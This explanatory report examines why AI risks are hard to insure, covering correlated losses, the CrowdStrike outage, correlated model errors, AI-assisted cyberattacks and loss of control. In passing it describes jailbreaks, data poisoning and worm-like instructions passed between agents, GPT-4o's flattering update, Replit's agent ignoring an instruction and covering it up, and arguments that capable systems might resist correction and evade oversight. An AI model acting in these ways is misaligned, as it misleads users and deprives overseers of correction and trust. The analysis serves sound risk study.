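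## Many losses from one failure

A policy limit of $25 million caps what an insurer owes one customer. If 1,000 customers with that limit make claims over the same failure, the insurer owes up to $25 billion. Insurers call the risk that one event produces claims on many policies accumulation risk. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses, CSIS reports. He thought they might cope with a very large loss at a single company, according to Leung and colleagues. Chubb, one of the insurers seeking AI exclusions, warns in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, its guide for corporate buyers, that AI makes losses more correlated, more severe and more uncertain.

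### What correlation does to a large pool

In the earlier example, 10,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $10 million if the losses are independent. Correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two companies' losses tend to occur together. It is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if both companies always lose in the same years.

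The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for every pair. If each of n policies has variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation, this works out as:

Variance of total losses = nσ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 policies and a ρ of only 0.01, the bracket equals about 101. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it grows about tenfold, from $10 million to $100 million.

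An underwriter would struggle to notice a correlation that small. If losses are independent, the chance that two given companies in the pool both suffer one in the same year is 1 in 10,000. A ρ of 0.01 raises that to about 2 in 10,000. The effect on the whole pool is large only because 10,000 policies form almost 50 million pairs.

Selling more policies doesn't help much either. Dividing the number of policies by the bracket gives the number of independent policies that would have the same relative variation. That number is 99 for this pool and would be 100 for a pool of a million policies.

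How much this adds to the premium depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose everyone's chance of loss varies from year to year, perhaps with the quality of that year's AI models. In one standard model (a beta distribution), claims in a 1-in-200 year are a little over $500 million, compared with $126 million for independent losses. The premium rises from $10,260 to about $14,000, which many customers would probably still pay.

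### One event that hits every customer

Now suppose that the companies all run the same AI model and only fail together. Each year there is a 1% chance that a defect in the model costs every company $1 million. Each company's expected loss is still $10,000, but in any given year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

The insurer has to be able to survive a 1-in-200 year, and a 1% event is more likely than that, so the insurer needs the full $10 billion. The expected-loss part of the premiums covers $100 million, and investors have to supply the other $9.9 billion. At 10% a year, their money costs $990 million, or $99,000 per policy, which brings the premium to about $109,000 for $1 million of cover. A company could keep $1 million of its own in reserve for about the same cost, so it gains almost nothing from joining the pool.

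A capital rule based on the 1-in-200 year would require no capital for a slightly rarer event, such as a defect with a 1-in-300 chance of occurring in a given year. The insurer could charge a few thousand dollars per policy, make a profit for decades, and then go bankrupt when all of its customers needed it.

Private insurers can still cover hurricanes because reinsurers use the same capital to back several unrelated disasters. Suppose a reinsurer backed ten pools like this one, each exposed to a different 1% event. The probability of two or more events in the same year would be about 0.4%, just below the 1-in-200 level. The reinsurer could therefore hold enough capital for one $10 billion event instead of ten, and the premium would fall to about $19,000.

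Dividing the customers among several AI providers has a similar but weaker effect. If three providers each served a third of the pool, and each had an independent 1% chance of a disastrous defect, the insurer would have to plan for one failure costing $3.3 billion, and the premium would be about $42,000. If the three providers' models shared their defects, the premium would rise back towards $109,000.

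### Where a shared failure could start

The real market is about as concentrated as the one in that example. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments. A provider could introduce a flaw that reaches every application built on its model, or withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on. Leung and colleagues think such an event is harder to insure than a hurricane, because it has no outside trigger such as a named storm and no obvious scale of severity. Insurers may therefore struggle to agree which claims belong to the same event. They also don't know how much they could lose, because nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on each provider.

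A company that uses two model providers may still rely on one cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, according to Trout and colleagues, so an outage at any of them could stop many agents at once. Widely used applications carry the same risk on a smaller scale. Researchers found a flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed confidential customer records.

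Other weaknesses could affect every provider's models. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, sometimes works on models from several companies. Someone could poison data that all the developers use for training, or write hidden instructions that each agent passes on to the next, like a computer worm. Many agents also connect to their tools through the same standard, the Model Context Protocol, so a flaw in it would affect far more than one provider's customers. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss.

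Losses can also spread when no single agent has an obvious fault. Trout and colleagues compare this with a stock market flash crash, in which trading programs react to each other's sales. They also describe a small case from early 2023, when people got Microsoft's Bing Chat to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts while searching the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. In a later experiment, two agents each correctly judged the same scam to be fake, but they checked their conclusion only by agreeing with each other, which left them overconfident. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time, so an insurer has almost nothing to base a price on.

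Courts can create correlated losses without any accident. If an appeal court widened businesses' liability for what their chatbots write, the chance of a successful claim might rise for every policyholder on the same day. A rise from 1% to 1.3% would ruin the insurer of the 10,000 companies. That insurer could raise its prices at the next renewal, but some liability policies pay for injuries that happened while they were in force, however late the claim arrives. American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, and Trout and colleagues partly blame changes in legal doctrine that insurers hadn't predicted.

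### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed and kept restarting. AI played no part, but this is the best recent example of one supplier's mistake causing losses at many companies within hours.

The most detailed estimate of the cost comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix sells insurance against cloud outages, so it has an interest in the subject. It estimated that 125 Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost a total of $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to pay 10% to 20% of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Gorelick (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the risk modeller CyberCube also expected the vast majority of the damage to be uninsured.

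The total was larger, because the Parametrix figure leaves out smaller companies, foreign ones, and businesses that lost money because a supplier was down. *CrowdStrike Disruption* (Cappelletti, 2024), an article for the Society of Actuaries, cites a preliminary Fitch Ratings estimate of roughly $5 billion to $9 billion in insured losses worldwide. Even the top of that range is about 6% of the $148 billion that Swiss Re expects insurers to pay for natural catastrophes in 2026.

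Insurers absorbed the CrowdStrike outage easily, partly because they had covered so little of it. Cappelletti explains that business interruption cover usually starts only after a waiting period of four to 12 hours, and CrowdStrike published a fix within 12 hours. Many customers also had high deductibles. Ordinary business interruption policies generally require physical damage, and some cyber policies cover attacks but not accidents.

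The waiting period would protect insurers much less in a longer outage. Suppose a company loses $1 million for every hour its systems are down and has a policy with a ten-hour waiting period. A 12-hour outage costs it $12 million, of which it can claim $2 million. A 120-hour outage costs it $120 million, of which it can claim $110 million if the policy limit is high enough. The outage is ten times as long, but the insurer pays 55 times as much. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights five days after the faulty CrowdStrike update. If most of CrowdStrike's customers had recovered as slowly, insurers would have paid much more.

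CrowdStrike paid for little of the damage. Delta claimed losses of $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. AI developers' standard terms contain similar caps, so customers and their insurers would probably bear most of the loss from a comparable AI failure.

The losses were also very uneven. The outage hit all six airlines in the Fortune 500, at an average cost of $143 million each. The 130 manufacturers lost only $36 million in total, which implies that about six of them had a significant loss. Parametrix concludes that insurers can limit this kind of risk by insuring companies of different sizes, in different industries and with different suppliers. This should work for AI as long as industries use different models, or use the same model for different things. A defect in how a model reads contracts might hurt law firms and banks but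 not farms. Diversifying would work less well against a defect that affected everything the model wrote.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to make it more agreeable. Many users found it sycophantic, and in some conversations it reinforced people's delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. It later said that users' thumbs-up ratings had helped push the model towards flattery, and that its pre-release checks had not included a test for sycophancy.

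When CrowdStrike's update failed, screens turned blue and everyone knew within minutes. ChatGPT kept working while it gave flattering answers, and each one looked ordinary to the person reading it. A waiting period doesn't help with this kind of failure because the system never goes down. An investigator would also have trouble separating the harm done that week from the harm the model might have done anyway.

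Nobody has published an estimate of what the update cost. If a similar change reached 500 million people and seriously harmed one in a million of them, there would be 500 victims. Their cases would seem unrelated until somebody compared the dates. At $10 million each, the victims would be owed $5 billion, more than 16 times OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks.

Even those 500 cases might not be a large accumulation for the insurance market, because the victims would sue OpenAI, whose insurers would owe no more than its policy limit. Insurers would face many separate policy limits only if thousands of businesses had built the same model into their own products and customers sued each of them. OpenAI lets such businesses stay on a fixed version of a model, so a bad update is less likely to reach all of them in the same week.

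### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several providers reduces the risk only if their models fail independently. A report from Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen distinguishes concentration, where many companies depend on one provider, from correlation, where separate systems fail in the same way because they share data, design or ways of reasoning. The researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*), so the report is better evidence of what insurers fear than of how similar the models are.

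Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

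Switching to another company's model made little difference. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often on Helm than models from different companies. On the other leaderboard, the gap was about seven points. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different designs. If that pattern holds as models improve, they will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be common to several models.

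Some of this agreement may be harmless. A well-written exam question has one especially tempting wrong answer, which would attract people too, and Kim and colleagues had no human comparison group. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so two models that both give the right answer to a mis-marked question count as making the same error.

A study of forecasting does offer a human comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and it was almost the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. (The people had answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.)

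Averaging forecasts from three equally accurate models cuts the variance of the error by two-thirds if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77, the pool formula gives a variance of (1 + 2 × 0.77) ÷ 3, or 85%, of a single model's, a reduction of only 15%.

But insurers can't put 0.77 into the formula for claims, because it measures how similarly models err on hard questions, and most errors never lead to a claim. Models' shared errors are also always present, so they might produce claims steadily rather than all at once. The danger is that a later event triggers many claims together. Suppose thousands of employees use different models to screen job applicants, and a court finds that one of the models discriminates unlawfully. Lawyers would then test the others, and if they shared the fault, claims for several years of decisions could arrive at the same time.

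Kim and colleagues' simulation shows how such a fault could affect job applicants. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people independently, all of them would have rejected 0.75^20 of the applicants, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a model picked at random from the group, about 20% got no interview anywhere. Much of that is reasonable, since applicants who suit the job badly should rank low everywhere. But if the models share a mistake, the same people would lose interviews at every firm.

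### Backups, patches and the record so far

Trout and colleagues list most of these dangers but also give several reasons why they may be smaller than they look. Most developers of AI applications keep a second provider ready as a backup. Each provider also runs several families of models, such as small fast ones and slower ones that reason at length, and these families tend to fail in different ways.

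Backups should work well against outages if companies test them. If one of three equal providers went down and all its customers switched, traffic at the other two would rise by half, possibly during their busiest hours. Trout and colleagues note that model providers, unlike the big cloud companies, don't yet have a proven record of staying online through shocks. Backups help much less when a model keeps running but produces errors, because nothing prompts the customer to switch, and the replacement may make the same mistake.

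Fast patching is a stronger point. Developers rebuild large parts of their AI systems every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to build up losses than asbestos did. OpenAI needed only days to undo the GPT-4o update. Yet that failure and CrowdStrike's both began with an update sent to customers very quickly. The ability to update every copy of a product overnight can spread a flaw as fast as a fix. Releasing each update to a small share of customers first would avoid much of this danger and keep most of the speed.

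Insurers protect themselves with low policy limits and exclusions for large failures at model providers. Trout and colleagues call these measures blunt but effective. They work now because the market for AI policies is small, but a limit applies only to each policy, so the total at risk grows with every policy sold. Cyber insurers may be taking on more of this risk than specialist AI insurers. According to Cueto, Reuters reported in August 2026 that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions. This helps customers but leaves those insurers exposed to the combined loss.

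The best argument against alarm is that no AI failure has yet caused a major loss across many companies. Allianz's *AI Risk* says losses lag behind a fast-rising risk. Netzwoche's *KI beschäftigt Versicherer mit Forderungen in Millionenhöhe* (2026), a Swiss news report on an analysis by Allianz Commercial, puts the value of AI-related claims in the millions, which is small for an insurer of that size. Allianz Commercial expects a marked increase. It also finds that claimants often struggle to prove that AI caused a loss or made it worse, so insurers could already have a series of losses with a common AI cause on record without having identified them as such.

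No major correlated loss has occurred in the four years since ChatGPT came out. If the yearly chance of one had been 10% throughout, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. The record is therefore evidence against expecting such a loss every year or two, but it is too short to tell a 10% yearly chance from a 1% chance, and those imply very different premiums. Businesses also relied on AI far less in 2023 than they do now, so the early years are weak evidence about the present risk.

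### Which shared failures insurers can carry

Leung and colleagues tested dependence on a few providers against their six criteria of insurability. They found that provider failures are random enough, that customers can't cause them on purpose, and that providers' incident reports give some idea of how often they happen. But the losses aren't independent, the possible loss has no clear limit, and no one would pay a premium that reflected it.

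That conclusion seems right for a specialist insurer that fully covers everything a provider might do wrong, like the insurer in the example that had to charge $109,000. The conclusion is too pessimistic for a global reinsurer that takes on a limited part of the risk and also covers hurricanes and earthquakes. If the reinsurer caps what it will pay for one event, it can treat an AI failure as one more disaster among many, at a price closer to the example's $19,000. The cap has to apply to all the policies together, and the contract has to define clearly what counts as one event.

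An outage at a model provider or a cloud company fits those terms fairly well. Its start and end are verifiable, waiting periods exclude short outages, and customers with tested backups lose less. To reach $50 billion, insured claims would have to be more than five times Fitch's highest figure for the CrowdStrike outage. A flaw in one popular application should be insurable too, because it affects only that application's customers, though insurers would first have to ask policyholders which applications they use.

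Harm from a model that gives bad answers unnoticed is harder to insure. Insurers can pay the early claims under ordinary limits, as they might for any defective product. But they can't reliably predict how many customers will rely on the answers before somebody notices, so they will probably keep the limits low or exclude the combined loss. Most of that loss would then be uninsured. A surprising court ruling is less likely to destroy the market, because insurers can change their terms within a year, but they could still lose heavily on policies they have already sold.

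Private insurers have no sound basis for covering a weakness shared by every major model, or a chain reaction among agents. Using several providers gives little protection against either, and no past event indicates how large the loss could be. Zurich and St. Gallen place risks whose scale and causes insurers can hardly determine in advance in the last of their four risk zones, and they suggest that especially large systemic losses may need public as well as private money. They note that risks can move between zones as controls improve. A weakness in every major model might become insurable if developers could show that they would detect it within hours and that customers could keep working without AI in the meantime.

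## Deliberate misuse of capable models

An attacker can choose victims and try again after a failure, whereas a faulty update harms whoever depends on it. Even so, most AI-assisted crime ends in ordinary insurance claims. In one case from 2026, an employee joined a Microsoft Teams call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive, checked the payment details with a fake law firm, and sent $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong. Woods (2026) reports in *Viewpoint* that the cyber insurer Coalition handled the claim. Like the larger Arup fraud, this case involved one victim and a known sum.

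Such claims have not overwhelmed insurers. Woods reports that the overall frequency of cyber claims stayed fairly stable from 2022 to 2025, as generative AI came into wide use. Typical claims are also manageable in size. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of 69,683 cyber claims. Half of those from large companies exceeded about $283,000, and 2.5% exceeded $22 million. Yet out of 1,000 such claims, the largest 25 would cost at least $550 million, nearly four times the most that the smallest 500 could cost.

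### From fraud to mass attack

Criminals used to spend hours reading through a stolen inbox to find something valuable, which limited how many inboxes were worth stealing. Suppose each search costs $200, and one inbox in 100 yields $10,000. The average return is $100 per inbox, so a criminal who searched inboxes at random would lose money and would have to pick rich targets instead. If AI cuts the cost to $5, almost any inbox is worth searching, even for a criminal who has gained no new skills.

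Coalition's claims data fit this account. Business email compromise claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. In February 2026, a service called EvilTokens began selling AI-assisted phishing to other criminals.

A service like that gives many attackers the same capability at about the same time. Each theft still has its own victim and a limited cost, but the chance of loss rises for an insurer's whole pool at once. Security companies saw something similar in October 2026, which they now call Black October. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and many estimated that breaches rose by between 30% and 100% that month. Clients of the broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks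 of May, according to *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026). Marsh attributes a significant number of them to AI, but it also blames companies for taking longer to contain attacks.

The Japanese insurer Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claim notifications that month. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026) reports that the company still expects the year's losses to stay within its plan. This is plausible, because one month at triple the normal rate adds two months' worth of claims, or about 17% of a normal year. The insurer of the 10,000 companies, which expects $100 million of claims and can pay about $128 million, would survive one such month but not two. If the higher rate lasted and the insurer remained solvent, it could raise its premiums at the next renewal.

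Repricing doesn't help when one attacker reaches thousands of targets within days. This can happen when malicious software spreads by itself, or when the attacker finds a flaw in a widely used program. In October, researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in the programming language PHP, which led European governments to take websites offline on the 21st. The researchers were on the defenders' side, so the main harm was probably lost service. A criminal who found the same flaws could have attacked many of those sites at once.

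In the largest theft of Black October, hackers took $6.3 billion from a single victim, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and three other companies froze about $2.5 billion of it, according to Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*. The net loss of $3.8 billion equals about 23% of the $16.6 billion that the data company GlobalData expects all cyber insurers to collect in premiums in 2026. Binance covered part of the loss from reserve funds for its derivatives business. It had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

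Binance's loss shows how much one intrusion can cost, but it is weak evidence of what AI adds to such attacks. Roberts found no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the attack, though its speed suggested that the hackers used AI to improve their methods. Binance says that internal AI tools, a tampered download and a fake recruitment process helped the hackers reach its engineers' devices. North Korea had already stolen very large sums from cryptocurrency exchanges before AI agents were much use to it.

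### Attackers who adapt and culprits who can't pay

Criminals, unlike fires, adapt when companies adopt a new defence. Many companies ask staff to confirm large payments by phone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time, so recognising a voice is now a much weaker check. Calling back on a known number still works, until attackers find a way around that too. An insurer's claims files therefore show only which precautions worked against past methods. If every insurer demands the same precaution, criminals also have a stronger reason to defeat it.

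Crime and cyber policies cover theft, even though insurable losses normally have to be accidental, because the loss is accidental from the victim's point of view. Liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended, so a thief's liability insurance would not compensate the victim. The cost of misuse therefore falls on the victims' own insurers, or on the victims themselves if they are uninsured. In a 2025 survey that Sano cites, only 8.8% of owners of small and medium-sized Japanese businesses said they had cyber insurance.

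An insurer that has paid a claim can normally sue whoever caused the loss. That right is of little use if nobody can identify the attacker, or if the attacker is a North Korean hacking unit, such as the one analysts blame for the Binance theft. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that terrorists with chemical or biological weapons would be liable but effectively judgment-proof.

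Lawyers for the victims would then try to hold the company that built the model liable. Weil and colleagues treat its liability as an open question. In a negligence case, the developer could argue that the criminal's choice, not its own carelessness, caused the harm. Courts are less receptive to that argument when the crime was foreseeable, and developers now publish long assessments of how people might misuse their models. American law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, but a court would have to decide that releasing a model is one. Weil and colleagues want strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some applications.

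Until courts or legislators settle when developers are liable for misuse, a developer's insurer has to guess both the chance of an attack and the chance that a court would hold the developer liable, then multiply the two. For an attack that would cost $5 billion, if the yearly chance is between 0.1% and 1% and the chance of liability is between 10% and 80%, the expected loss is between $500,000 and $40 million a year. Few developers would buy insurance priced at the top of that range.

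### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread around the world from infected Ukrainian accounting software. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The malware infected 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck and caused the company more than $1.4 billion in losses, according to the National Law Review. Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance. Nobody disputed that the policies covered destroyed data and software, according to Reed Smith's *Lessons from Merck v. Ace*.

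The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by governments, military forces or agents of either, regardless of what else had contributed to the loss (Masters, 2022). A consultant for the insurers had concluded that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely responsible, according to Simpson Thacher's *New Jersey Appellate Court Affirms That War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage* (2023). *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel* (2023) reports that a lawyer for AIG argued that the exclusion was tailor-made for an act of war by a nation-state.

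Merck won at trial in December 2021. The judge considered it critical that the clause never mentioned cyberattacks, although both sides knew about them when they agreed to the policies (DAC Beachcroft, *Merck prevails on war clause appeal*, 2023). An appeal court upheld the decision in May 2023. Judge Heidi Currier wrote that the exclusion "requires the involvement of military action" and did not extend to every government act motivated by ill will (Murphy, *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for 'Hostile/Warlike Action'*). On that reading, Merck was covered even if Russia had launched the attack.

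Almost six years after the attack, eight of the 26 insurers in Merck's programme were still fighting its claim on appeal, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023). They settled in January 2024, before New Jersey's supreme court could hear the case. Many of the small businesses hit in a mass attack could not wait that long for their money, as a large drug company can.

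Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. A North Korean theft from a single company would probably still be insurable, but a state-backed attack that shut down a country's hospitals and power supply might not be. The exclusion therefore removes cover for the attacks that would hurt the most people.

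AI could also make these clauses harder to apply. Investigators sometimes treat the skill behind an attack as evidence that a state was involved, but that evidence is weaker if ordinary criminals can rent the same skill. Insurers normally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so they might have to pay for an attack that nobody can attribute. This would be good for the victims, but an insurer facing thousands of claims could fail before paying them all.

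### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that one was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

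Anthropic gave a group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos so that they could fix their software first, and committed $100 million in free use of the model. The programmer Simon Willison judged it necessary to restrict the model in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The US government later asked Anthropic to restrict two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking ability. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, before a public release on 9 July.

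These restrictions are good evidence that the capability exists, since companies don't usually turn away paying customers without a reason. They are much weaker evidence of how large future losses will be. Criminals never exploit most software flaws, and the cost of those they do exploit depends on how many organisations have not installed the fix. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI cyberattacks were months away (Insurance Business, *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away*, 2026). The October surge fits that warning in timing and frequency, but it did not include an attack on the scale of NotPetya.

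Claims data can't settle the matter yet either. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, but that it isn't among the top 20 causes of insurance claims. Most insurers can't track AI's part in a loss, and would record an AI-assisted break-in as a cyber claim.

### Open weights can't be recalled

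A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban accounts and add safeguards, but these controls are imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But the developer could notice the misuse during any of those attempts if they were made on its servers.

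The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and run a copy. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says such models help research and widen access to powerful tools, but points out that nobody can contain them after release and that users can retrain them to bypass their safeguards. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within about a week, but a developer that finds its open model gives dangerous help can only publish a safer version, and the old copies keep working. Misuse of an open model can therefore fail the test that a harm has an end. It often fails the test of a traceable cause as well, because no company holds a log of what the attacker asked.

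Insurers also lose the information they would use to set a premium when a model is released openly. They can charge the developer of a hosted model according to how much customers use it, but the developer of an open model may not know how many copies exist. A small developer could give a model away, earn nothing from its users and be unable to pay the damages if one of them causes a disaster.

The same 2025 update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap has held, anyone will be able to download a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. Defenders will have had up to a year's head start, which is much more valuable for a browser that updates itself overnight than for a hospital device that nobody has updated in a decade.

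### What the biological assessments establish

In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This finding is weaker than it may sound, because testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. They rely instead on knowledge questions and harmless laboratory exercises. Good results on those don't prove that a novice would succeed, but they do leave the companies without evidence that their models are safe.

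Specialised biological tools, which scientists use for tasks such as designing proteins, have fewer safeguards than chatbots. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the British institute BISI, reports that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools is therefore both risky and freely available. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. These figures describe what the tools might contribute to when experts use them, and there are few experts in this field.

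Sceptics put more weight on the physical work of making a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread disease in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, far short of a global catastrophe. A chatbot can't supply materials or manual skill. It might have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, however, and analysts still disagree about whether Aum mainly lacked knowledge or practical skill. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them. That case suggests that expertise makes a difference, but it doesn't show that a model can replace it.

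This evidence doesn't give an insurer a loss estimate. The known biological attacks were small, while COVID-19 cost the United States about $20 trillion. That figure shows how much a pandemic can cost, but not how likely anyone is to start one with a model's help. Many commercial policies exclude communicable disease, and often biological attacks too, so private insurers would pay little of the loss.

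### How far defence can limit the loss

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can search their own code openly and with full access, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD bug after human inspection had missed it for 27 years, and OpenBSD's developers have since patched it. Defences outside the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, also worked at Binance. The companies that froze $2.5 billion recovered 40% of what was stolen without needing to know how the hackers got in.

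Insurers' prices also suggest that they don't expect a disaster soon. *US cybercrime losses hit $21bn as SMB coverage gap persists* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that cyber insurance rates kept falling in 2025, even as reported US cybercrime losses rose 26% to $21 billion. Insurers may be right that their customers have become harder to attack, or they may be underpricing to win business, as cyber insurers did in the 2010s. In either case, most of them set those prices before Black October.

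A shortage of specialists limited defence against the October attacks, which average losses would not reveal. On 29 October, the Israeli security company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year, its chief executive told Satter. Companies under attack all need the same few specialists, so each waits longer when more companies are attacked. If the number of attacks doubles and each takes 50% longer to contain, the total time businesses spend offline triples. AI may eventually do much of the specialists' work, which would ease the shortage.

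Better defences make a mass attack less likely and quicker to contain, but they don't cap its cost. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that the reinsurer regards "extreme cyber accumulation" as beyond the private sector's capacity. Swiss Re treats this as true by definition, so it isn't evidence that such an event is likely. An attack that produced $50 billion of insured claims would use up three years of the world's cyber premiums, and insurers need most of that money for ordinary claims like the $190,000 deepfake fraud.

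## Loss of control over AI systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Unlike fraud and sabotage, loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm.

Most disobedient software falls well short of that. Replit's agent ignored an instruction and covered up the result, but its user could have switched it off at any moment and soon recovered the data. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, would call this a deviation, meaning an event that does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. They work at the safety lab Apollo Research, and they grade events by how much damage they do and how hard it is to stop them. In "bounded" loss of control the damage is great, and people can contain it only with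 difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. (Their "bounded" is much looser than a locally bounded harm, and could easily include a societal-scale loss.)

Some legal definitions are much broader. Stix and colleagues quote a 2025 US Senate bill whose definition includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that covers the Replit deletion. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model and doesn't require the loss to be permanent. An insurer that copied either wording into an exclusion would remove cover for ordinary agent failures as well as disasters.

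### The argument in four premises

The usual argument concerns systems that actively resist correction. It rests on a theory called instrumental convergence, which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Whatever a goal-directed system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable one will tend to seek both. As premises, the argument runs:

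1. AI systems become capable enough to resist correction.
2. Some of them pursue aims their developers did not intend.
3. Safeguards fail to stop them.
4. Nobody can reverse the result.

Today's systems show early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, but don't appear to have them at levels that would enable it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that faster research would close the gap quickly. They point out that a program can teach itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken so long only because current methods need so much data. It also expects AI companies to be the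 first to use the most capable models, with little regulation to slow them down.

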